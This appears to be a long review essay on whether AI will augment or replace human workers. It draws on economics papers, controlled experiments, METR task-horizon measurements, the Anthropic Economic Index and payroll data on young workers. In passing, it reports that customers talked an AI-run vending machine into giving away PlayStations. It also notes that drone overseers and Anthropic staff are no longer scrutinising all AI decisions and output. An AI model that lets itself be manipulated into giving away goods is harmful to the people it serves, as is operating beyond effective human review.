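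### Rivalry between states

A government can protect a company that keeps its human reviewers by requiring competitors to keep theirs, but no authority can do the same for governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation to lose ground to states that hand more of this work to AI. Gwern argues that military drones already show this pressure. The United States Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutinizing them. The Pentagon had insisted that a person would always make the decision, but by 2019 its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

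How far the argument extends beyond weapons depends on whether keeping people in their jobs lowers a country's output by a fixed share or slows its growth. Suppose a law that keeps human teachers, judges and accountants makes a country 5 percent poorer than its rival. If both then grow at the same rate, the country stays 5 percent poorer, which it can probably tolerate. Now suppose the law requires human workers in research and in building new machines, and holds the country's growth to 2 percent a year while its rival grows at 5 percent. The rival's economy would be twice as large after 24 years. Barnett and colleagues have something like this second case in mind when they warn that any nation that forgoes AI will quickly fall far behind.

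Rivalry between states therefore creates the most pressure to replace people in weapons and research, and the least in local services. This is a problem for a plan to preserve human leverage, because the jobs governments could most safely reserve for people are the ones whose holders would be least missed. Agreements between states might protect people in more important roles, but compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector who can count missiles can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a strike before approving it.

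States also have a reason to replace people that is unrelated to foreign rivals. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if the state can control them, don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler might accept a less capable AI administration in return for that obedience. Human officials' ability to refuse orders, which makes them valuable to everyone else, would then be a reason to replace them.

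### Why firms may automate too much

Employers can have a similar motive. Acemoglu and colleagues describe several reasons why firms might replace people even when it is wasteful. One is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they have a union or because a profitable product depends on what they know. Economists call the excess a rent.

Suppose a specialist earns $50 an hour and could produce and earn $35 in her next-best job. A machine that does her present work costs $40 an hour, so her employer saves $10 by replacing her. But the economy now uses $40 of resources to free a worker who produces $35 elsewhere, so total output falls by $5 an hour. The firm gains because the specialist loses her rent, the $15 she earned above her next-best wage. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn rents.

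Workers' rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, often come from their leverage, so leverage can give employers a reason to automate. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz likewise find in a formal model that when workers have market power, profit-maximizing firms choose innovations that make those workers easier to replace, even if this reduces efficiency. A policy that made workers more essential would therefore also give employers more reason to look for ways to do without them.

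The argument from rents shows that some replacement is profitable only because it changes who gets the money. The argument holds even if the AI is perfectly reliable, but only within a certain range of AI prices. Once the machine costs $30 an hour, replacing the specialist raises total output, and correcting the market failure would no longer save her job. As AI improves, the correction matters for fewer jobs.

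Acemoglu and colleagues find other distortions among developers. The leading AI companies keep building automation software because they know how to make it and sell it to large businesses, and they may see tools for workers as a threat to their main products. Start-ups that build on the large companies' platforms, or hope to sell to them, have reason to follow. Acemoglu and colleagues grant that the market might eventually correct this if tools for workers are as valuable as they believe, since an outsider could profit by supplying them. They also admit that their account of where investment goes is based on anecdote, because no authoritative estimates exist.

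Acemoglu and colleagues say most of the field's researchers are also motivated by the belief that building AGI is the highest goal of computer science. Whether this motive is a distortion depends on how close AGI is. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to build tools for workers whose jobs it expects to disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is anywhere near, but if they are wrong, the companies they criticize will have made a reasonable forecast.

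Government has the most influence where it is the main customer. Public insurance programs paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues propose using this buying power to favor tools that support nurses and teachers. Competitors can't undercut a hospital for keeping nurses if the government body that pays its bills requires them. Voters would still have to accept the cost, which would grow as automation got cheaper.

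### When steering is worth its cost

Korinek and Stiglitz ask how a planner who cares about workers would choose among technologies. If she can redistribute money at no cost, she should choose whichever technology produces the most and then share the gains. In their main case she can't redistribute money at all, so she uses her choice of technology to influence what people earn.

Most governments are somewhere in between, and for them the choice depends on how much money redistribution wastes. Suppose technology A produces $100, of which workers get $40 and owners get $60. Technology B produces only $95, but workers get $50 and owners get $45. Choosing B gives workers another $10 and costs owners $15. The government could instead choose A and tax the owners to give workers the same $10. If a fifth of the tax is lost on the way, owners pay $12.50, so they are better off than under B and workers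 are no worse off. If half is lost, owners pay $20, and B is better. In this example, steering toward B is better than redistribution when more than a third of the tax is lost.

To carry out the planner's choice, the government taxes or subsidizes each technology. Left alone, a firm develops a technology until a further step adds nothing to output. With a tax of τ per step, it stops when a further step adds exactly τ. Korinek and Stiglitz derive the right tax as

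τ = −F_ℓA · E[ℓ(u′ − E[u′])]

where F_ℓA is the effect of the technology on the pay of each kind of labor and capital, ℓ is how much of each a person owns, and u′ is how much another dollar is worth to that person. E is an average over people, weighted by how much the planner cares about each. A technology that raises the pay of labor owned mainly by poorer people gets a negative tax, which is a subsidy.

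Their results don't always favor tools that make workers more productive. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, which they consider the more realistic case, a planner who wants higher wages should improve machines instead, because better machines make labor relatively scarce. Making workers more productive has the opposite effect.

The 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress* adds that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology devalues labor, but past a threshold its benefits decline and redistribution becomes the better policy. Suppose labor has lost so much value that technology A gives workers only $2 out of $100, while technology B, which favors workers more, gives them $3 out of $95. Choosing B takes $6 from owners to give workers $1 more, so redistribution is better unless it wastes more than five sixths of the money.

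Korinek and Stiglitz show when steering is desirable for workers' welfare. Their basic model has no foreign rivals, so it can't show that a country could sustain steering under pressure from abroad. It also doesn't count leverage as a benefit. Someone who values leverage would keep steering for longer than they recommend, because transfers don't preserve it. But if labor's share of income were only 2 or 3 percent, steering wouldn't preserve much leverage either.

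### Reliability, local knowledge and delay

Several reasons to expect AI to replace workers slowly depend on its present faults. One is that AI has to be flawless to replace a worker but not to help one. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, add that modern AI is less trustworthy on its own than conventional software because it doesn't follow fixed rules. They mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations. As long as such failures are common and expensive, it makes economic sense to keep people to review AI's work. If AI becomes reliable, this argument fails, even if the software still doesn't follow fixed rules.

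In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also make an argument that doesn't depend on errors. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners fail because much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and unwritten. An accountant knows things about her clients that a distant AI company doesn't, such as who forgets invoices and who is about to sell his shop, however good the company's model is at tax law.

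Hayek's argument supports spreading decisions out, but not necessarily among people. An AI system installed in the shop, with access to its messages and accounts, could learn much of what the accountant knows. The models that Drago and Laine want small businesses to adapt for themselves would capture such knowledge for the benefit of whoever owns them. If the accountant's employer owns the model, she may have helped train her own replacement.

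Their case for delay holds even if agents win in the end, provided people use the extra years. But expectations can shorten the delay. People and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, an effect Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a course costs $60,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises a graduate's pay by $15,000 a year. A student who expects the job to last ten years would earn an extra $150,000, but one who expects it to last three would earn only $45,000 more and doesn't enroll. A few years later, employers can't find trained people and turn to AI sooner than they otherwise would have.

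A widespread belief that replacement is inevitable could thus help bring it about, much as a rumor can ruin a sound bank by sending depositors to withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the bank run to illustrate that people act on their interpretation of a situation. He thinks the expectation of replacement could also lead people to resist it. In what he calls a social singularity, the prospect of very advanced AI disrupts society before the technology arrives. Workers who expect to lose their leverage have reason to use it while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as guides to what might happen, and they don't show that such resistance would succeed.

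## What controlled experiments show people add to AI

Whether a company gains from having an accountant work on its AI's tax returns depends on how much worse the returns would be without her. Researchers can measure this only if they also test the AI alone. Suppose accountants get 80 percent of returns right unaided and 90 percent right with AI. The AI clearly helps the accountants, but they may not improve its returns. If the AI alone gets 85 percent right, adding an accountant raises accuracy by five points, but if it gets 95 percent right, adding one lowers accuracy by five points.

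Few experiments compare people using AI with the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 451 experiments that compared people using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with people working without it. Only 54 of them, or 12 percent, also measured the AI alone.

### Workers with AI compared with workers without it

Noy and Zhang reported one of the first large trials in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. Many of them submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, so part of the gain came from ChatGPT doing the task rather than from people doing it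 better.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent better. The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and consultants who used it on that problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Many of them didn't notice that they could have solved the problem without the AI.

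Trials with software developers have given less consistent results. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI saved about 21 percent of their time, with a wide margin of error. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. One plausible reason for the slowdown is that they already knew their code well, so AI could add little.

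METR, which ran that trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18 percent for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. METR considers both unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't show what the AI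 could do without them.

Time savings can also exaggerate what workers gain. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it matters little to the project, and she might never have built it without AI.

Across their 451 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues find that people with AI outperform people without it by an average Hedges' g of 0.53. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70 percent of people without it. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, so the true average may be lower.

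### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, covers 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

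Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations also did worse at choosing among fixed options than at creating something, such as a text or an image. Creative tasks showed a slight gain, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

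One experiment in the review suggests how this happens. Participants drawn from the same pool used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. On hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with AI, so removing the person would have raised accuracy by four points. On birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with AI, so removing the person would have lowered accuracy by 17 points.

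Both teams could have done better. If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, a person who always knew which to believe would have been right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 percent of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27), because at least one of the two was right that often. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer whom AI overtakes has fewer errors to catch and also becomes worse at telling an error from a correct answer she doesn't understand.

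Comparing a team with the better of the person and the AI somewhat disadvantages the team. If the two are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and the team will be compared with whichever was luckier. This could explain part of a small average loss, but it is unlikely to explain the gap on hotel reviews, where the AI led people by 18 points.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall result. In the 54 generative AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues could use for their 2026 review, teams scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone, or 0.20 below without outliers. The difference from the earlier figure of 0.23 is too small to establish a trend. AI agents did the review's searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models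 that are no longer the best available.

The most encouraging finding for advocates of augmentation is that, in the 2026 data, teams in which people and AI divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the person or the AI alone. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In more than 95 percent of the systems it covered, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The 2026 result is a correlation, but it fits Drago and Laine's proposal to build AI that performs some of an agent's functions and leaves others to a person. Under that arrangement, the person is needed only as long as she does her part better than the AI would.

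### Doctors and diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through written descriptions of difficult cases. Half the doctors had GPT-4, and half had only the usual reference sources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

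The doctors gained almost nothing from access to an AI that diagnosed better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test these explanations. If the problem was how doctors used the tool, better design should help.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, tested such a design. The clinician and a customized GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the program then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent for those using conventional sources. The AI alone scored 90 percent. The design therefore closed up to two thirds of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the results don't show that the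 clinicians added anything, since doctors can get closer to the AI's score just by deferring to it more often.

Doctors did better on questions about treatment and follow-up, which often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were close to those of GPT-4 alone, but the comparison was too imprecise to tell whether the doctors helped, since their effect might have been anywhere from a nine-point loss to a seven-point gain.

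All three trials used written cases, so somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A hospital that dismissed its doctors because of the 92 percent score would have nobody to do that work. The trials also used GPT-4, a 2023 model. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, making them harder for a doctor to improve on.

### How long the partnership lasted in chess

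Each of these experiments tested AI at a single point in time. Chess provides a record of one task over decades, as programs went from losing to the best players to beating them easily. This record comes from tournaments, not controlled experiments, so differences in hardware and preparation also affected the results.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year he helped introduce advanced chess, which Gwern cites as an example of people and programs playing together. The best evidence that people still added something comes from a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recounts that two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, a specialized chess machine, was no match for a strong player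 with a laptop. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at getting their computers to examine positions deeply.

The partnership therefore remained useful for at least eight years after the champion's defeat. This is an exception to the meta-analysis, in which people usually made a stronger AI worse. The winning amateurs compared several programs and decided where each should look further, rather than overriding them with their own judgment of the position. That is a different skill from playing chess well.

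The date when people stopped helping is less certain. Gwern's estimate of about 2007 may be too early, because the press reported that human-computer teams still had a better overall record than programs playing alone in a 2014 online tournament. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may spend days consulting programs over one move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Once programs play well enough to avoid losing, even a perfect adviser can add little. The advantage therefore lasted between ten and twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

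### The seven-year forecast

Drago and Laine based their hope for a long partnership partly on METR's measurements of what AI can do unaided. METR's researchers introduced their method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then record which ones an AI agent completes. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The agent itself usually finishes faster. METR fits a curve that can be written as

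p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a β of about 0.81.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine forecast that AI would take almost seven years to reach month-long tasks and almost nine to reach year-long ones, both at 80 percent reliability. At the time, the best AI could complete tasks of about 15 minutes at that reliability. Both forecasts fit a calculation that counts every hour of the day and night, which makes a month 730 hours. That is about 2,900 times 15 minutes, or 11.5 doublings, which take 6.7 years at seven months each. A working month has only about 167 hours,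 which would have given 5.5 years even on the old trend of seven-month doublings.

Progress has since been faster. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is still about 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, AI can now complete tasks of about seven hours with 80 percent reliability. If the doubling continues at that pace, AI would reach a working month after another 4.5 doublings, in about March 2028. It would reach even a 730-hour month by late 2028, instead of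 early 2032 as Drago and Laine's figures implied.

The estimate is rough because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates.

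A one-month horizon also wouldn't mean that AI could do a month of an employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and that the times are those of a newcomer without background knowledge. An employee who knows the project might be much faster. An employer would also need a success rate far above 50 or even 80 percent before dismissing a reviewer. In the earlier example of the tax company, the review stopped paying for itself when the AI got 96 percent of returns right. If GPT-5's curve held at that level, its horizon there would be about three minutes, and a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high reliability because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

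Drago and Laine also expected vague work to resist AI longer, and this has held up better. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of task and don't show how fast AI is improving at them.

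OpenAI's own figures suggest a similar gap between tidy tasks and ordinary work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's data, OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's curve, with GPT-5's β, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 89 percent of three-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring model training, but at only 29 percent of jobs that involved building environments for training or testing models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

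Naam has good reason to doubt that the horizons carry over to real work, but OpenAI's figures are also rising quickly. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 percent in March, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One of them still believed he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

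### What trials leave out

An experimenter has to choose a task before measuring how well anyone does it, so trials can't count the new tasks that AI may create for people. An experiment on electricians in 1900, for example, couldn't have included work on computer networks. The 2024 meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, because it required a score for people alone and a score for AI alone. If new tasks are the main way technology has kept people necessary, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, trials will miss the most important part of the human contribution.

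Trials also test only parts of jobs. An accountant prepares tax returns, but she also persuades clients to find their receipts, notices when a business is failing and answers to the tax authority when something goes wrong. An AI that prepares returns better than she does might leave her with a smaller job, a different one or none. In most experiments, even the AI working "alone" relies on researchers to choose the problem, supply the information and judge the answer. A company that removed its staff would have to automate those steps too or keep someone to do them.

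A trial also can't show what happens to wages, because an experiment with a few dozen accountants doesn't change the price of a tax return or how many people want one. Workers' leverage is even harder to measure, since it depends on what the economy would lose if thousands of accountants stopped work together. Sending one accountant home shows only how well the AI does while everyone else is still working.

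## What usage records, employment data and surveys show

Usage records show which tasks people choose to hand to AI outside experiments, and employment data show whether firms still hire people for the remaining tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index is the most detailed public series of usage records. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published six editions since early 2025, each based on a sample of anonymized conversations.

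### How the index separates augmentation from automation

Anthropic has Claude sort each conversation into one of five types, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user might ask Claude to edit an email and then reply "make it more casual". In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check work the user has already done.

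The line between automation and augmentation is thin, because a user who asks for changes to a drafted email may be counted as doing either, depending on how much of the thinking Claude attributes to the user and how much to the AI.

In January 2025, 56 percent of conversations in the chat product were augmentation and 41 percent were automation. The second edition, published that March, reported little change. By August, automation led by 49 percent to 47, and directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 percent. By November, augmentation led again, by 52 percent to 45, and the directive share had fallen to 32 percent. In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to collaborate with Claude. It still sees the underlying trend as toward automation, because the automated share remained higher than in January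 2025. In February 2026, augmentation stood at 53 percent, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The latest edition, from June, gives no overall split in its main text.

Businesses often connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface, so there may be nobody typing. In August 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of this business use as automation, and automation was still dominant in November. PPC Land reports that automation's share "decreased sharply" in February 2026, but attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, so it isn't good evidence that businesses had brought people back into these workflows.

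The chat figures are also hard to interpret because automated work has been leaving the chat product. The March edition, Anthropic (2026), found coding tasks moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows in the programming interface. If 52 of 100 chats are augmentation and ten of the 48 automated ones move elsewhere, augmentation's share rises to 58 percent, although nobody has become more involved in their work.

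In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and Cowork, its product for office tasks, with its coding agent, Claude Code. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median session in Claude Code contained a single human prompt. Claude also scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy in Claude Code, on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. Much of the gap remained when the products ran the same model, which supports Drago and Laine's belief that product design affects how much people do. But people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy.

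None of these figures measures whether AI has replaced anybody, because the index classifies how a user works with Claude, not who would have done the work otherwise. If a shop owner asks Claude to explain tax deductions and then files his own return, the index counts this as augmentation, although his accountant has lost a client. If the accountant tells Claude to sort a folder of receipts, the index counts that as automation, although she keeps the client and has more time for others.

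The index more plausibly measures something important when researchers compare whole occupations, because its automation shares are related to who gets hired.

### Software development moves to agents

Drago and Laine took Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, as proof that a product can keep people in charge. The AI proposes changes, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects them. Developers have since moved toward agents that can work for hours before a person looks at the result.

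Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own staff. It sells the agents it describes and was preparing to offer shares to the public, so it had reason to present the agents favorably. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of code changes each engineer submitted grew about fivefold. After 192 engineers adopted coding agents, their output rose sharply compared with that of 74 who hadn't. The number of code changes is a poor measure of their usefulness, though, and engineers with an agent may submit many small ones.

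People at Anthropic still direct this work, but they can't review all of it. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff instead build tools to monitor the agents and decide which output to check more closely. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step.

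The waiting shows that the company still depends on its employees' decisions, but it also gives the company a strong reason to depend on them less. Without the waiting, a session would take a fifth of the time. The company wouldn't produce five times as much, because employees already run several agents at once, but it would gain something from every decision it could safely leave to an agent.

Hiring has shifted most against junior staff, whose share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27 to 9 percent. About a third of the managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. The company was growing quickly and still hired more technical staff in total, so the change was in whom it wanted to hire. Managers put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical knowledge.

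Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) similarly reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the Japanese news site HeadTopics, employees had lost jobs to automation at only two of the companies, while about two thirds had cut hiring because of AI and ten had increased it. These companies chose to buy Claude and agreed to talk about it, so they aren't typical, but payroll data covering millions of workers also show employers adjusting through hiring.

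### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, and compare employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

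They find no general loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

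Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched the payroll records to the Anthropic index to separate automation from augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose use of Claude leaned one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) more toward automation. The relationship weakened with age. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Later editions of the index gave similar results.

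This is the best evidence so far that the distinction matters beyond people's conversations with AI. It fits the idea that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks but complements what they learn through practice. But the occupations in which people delegate most to Claude also differ in other ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured an effect of AI.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, and used differences in whether employers encouraged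 adoption. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard conducted their surveys in late 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were common. Comparing the pay and hours of employed people can also miss those whom employers never hired. The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots hadn't yet changed much for existing workers, which the American payroll data also show.

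### Other explanations for the gap

Other changes also affected young office workers at about the time AI arrived. Interest rates rose from March 2022, and Google economists blamed them for the decline (Fortune, 2026). But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed groups stayed at about 18 percentage points. The gap also persisted when they excluded technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

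Remote work is a stronger candidate explanation, because it may make young people harder to train. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and junior employment shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They suspect differences in the data explain the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

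In the payroll study, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, cutting the gap from 18 to 9 percentage points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The smaller figures are the better estimate if the pandemic damaged students' education or demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for college removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

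The timing is also ambiguous. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on their peers during the pandemic and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline could be a return to normal, but the other 17 took them below their position in 2018 and 2019, and they were still losing ground in 2026. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so any decline that began well before then must have had some other cause at first.

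The most serious doubt comes from national statistics. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point widening of the gap to a 1.1-point narrowing. The payroll sample is drawn from ADP's clients, which are larger than the average employer and have more staff in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of it. Even so, the gap may have grown only about a sixth as much nationally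 as in the payroll sample, at least until 2024.

AI probably explains some of the decline since then, because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and the decline is concentrated among young workers in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. How much AI explains is still unknown.

### What workers want from AI

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Each worker rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted AI to completely handle tasks from their own job. They were first asked to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

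For 46 percent of tasks, workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above the midpoint. They most often wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, welcoming automation for only 17 percent of tasks. One said they would use AI for project management but never to replace artists.

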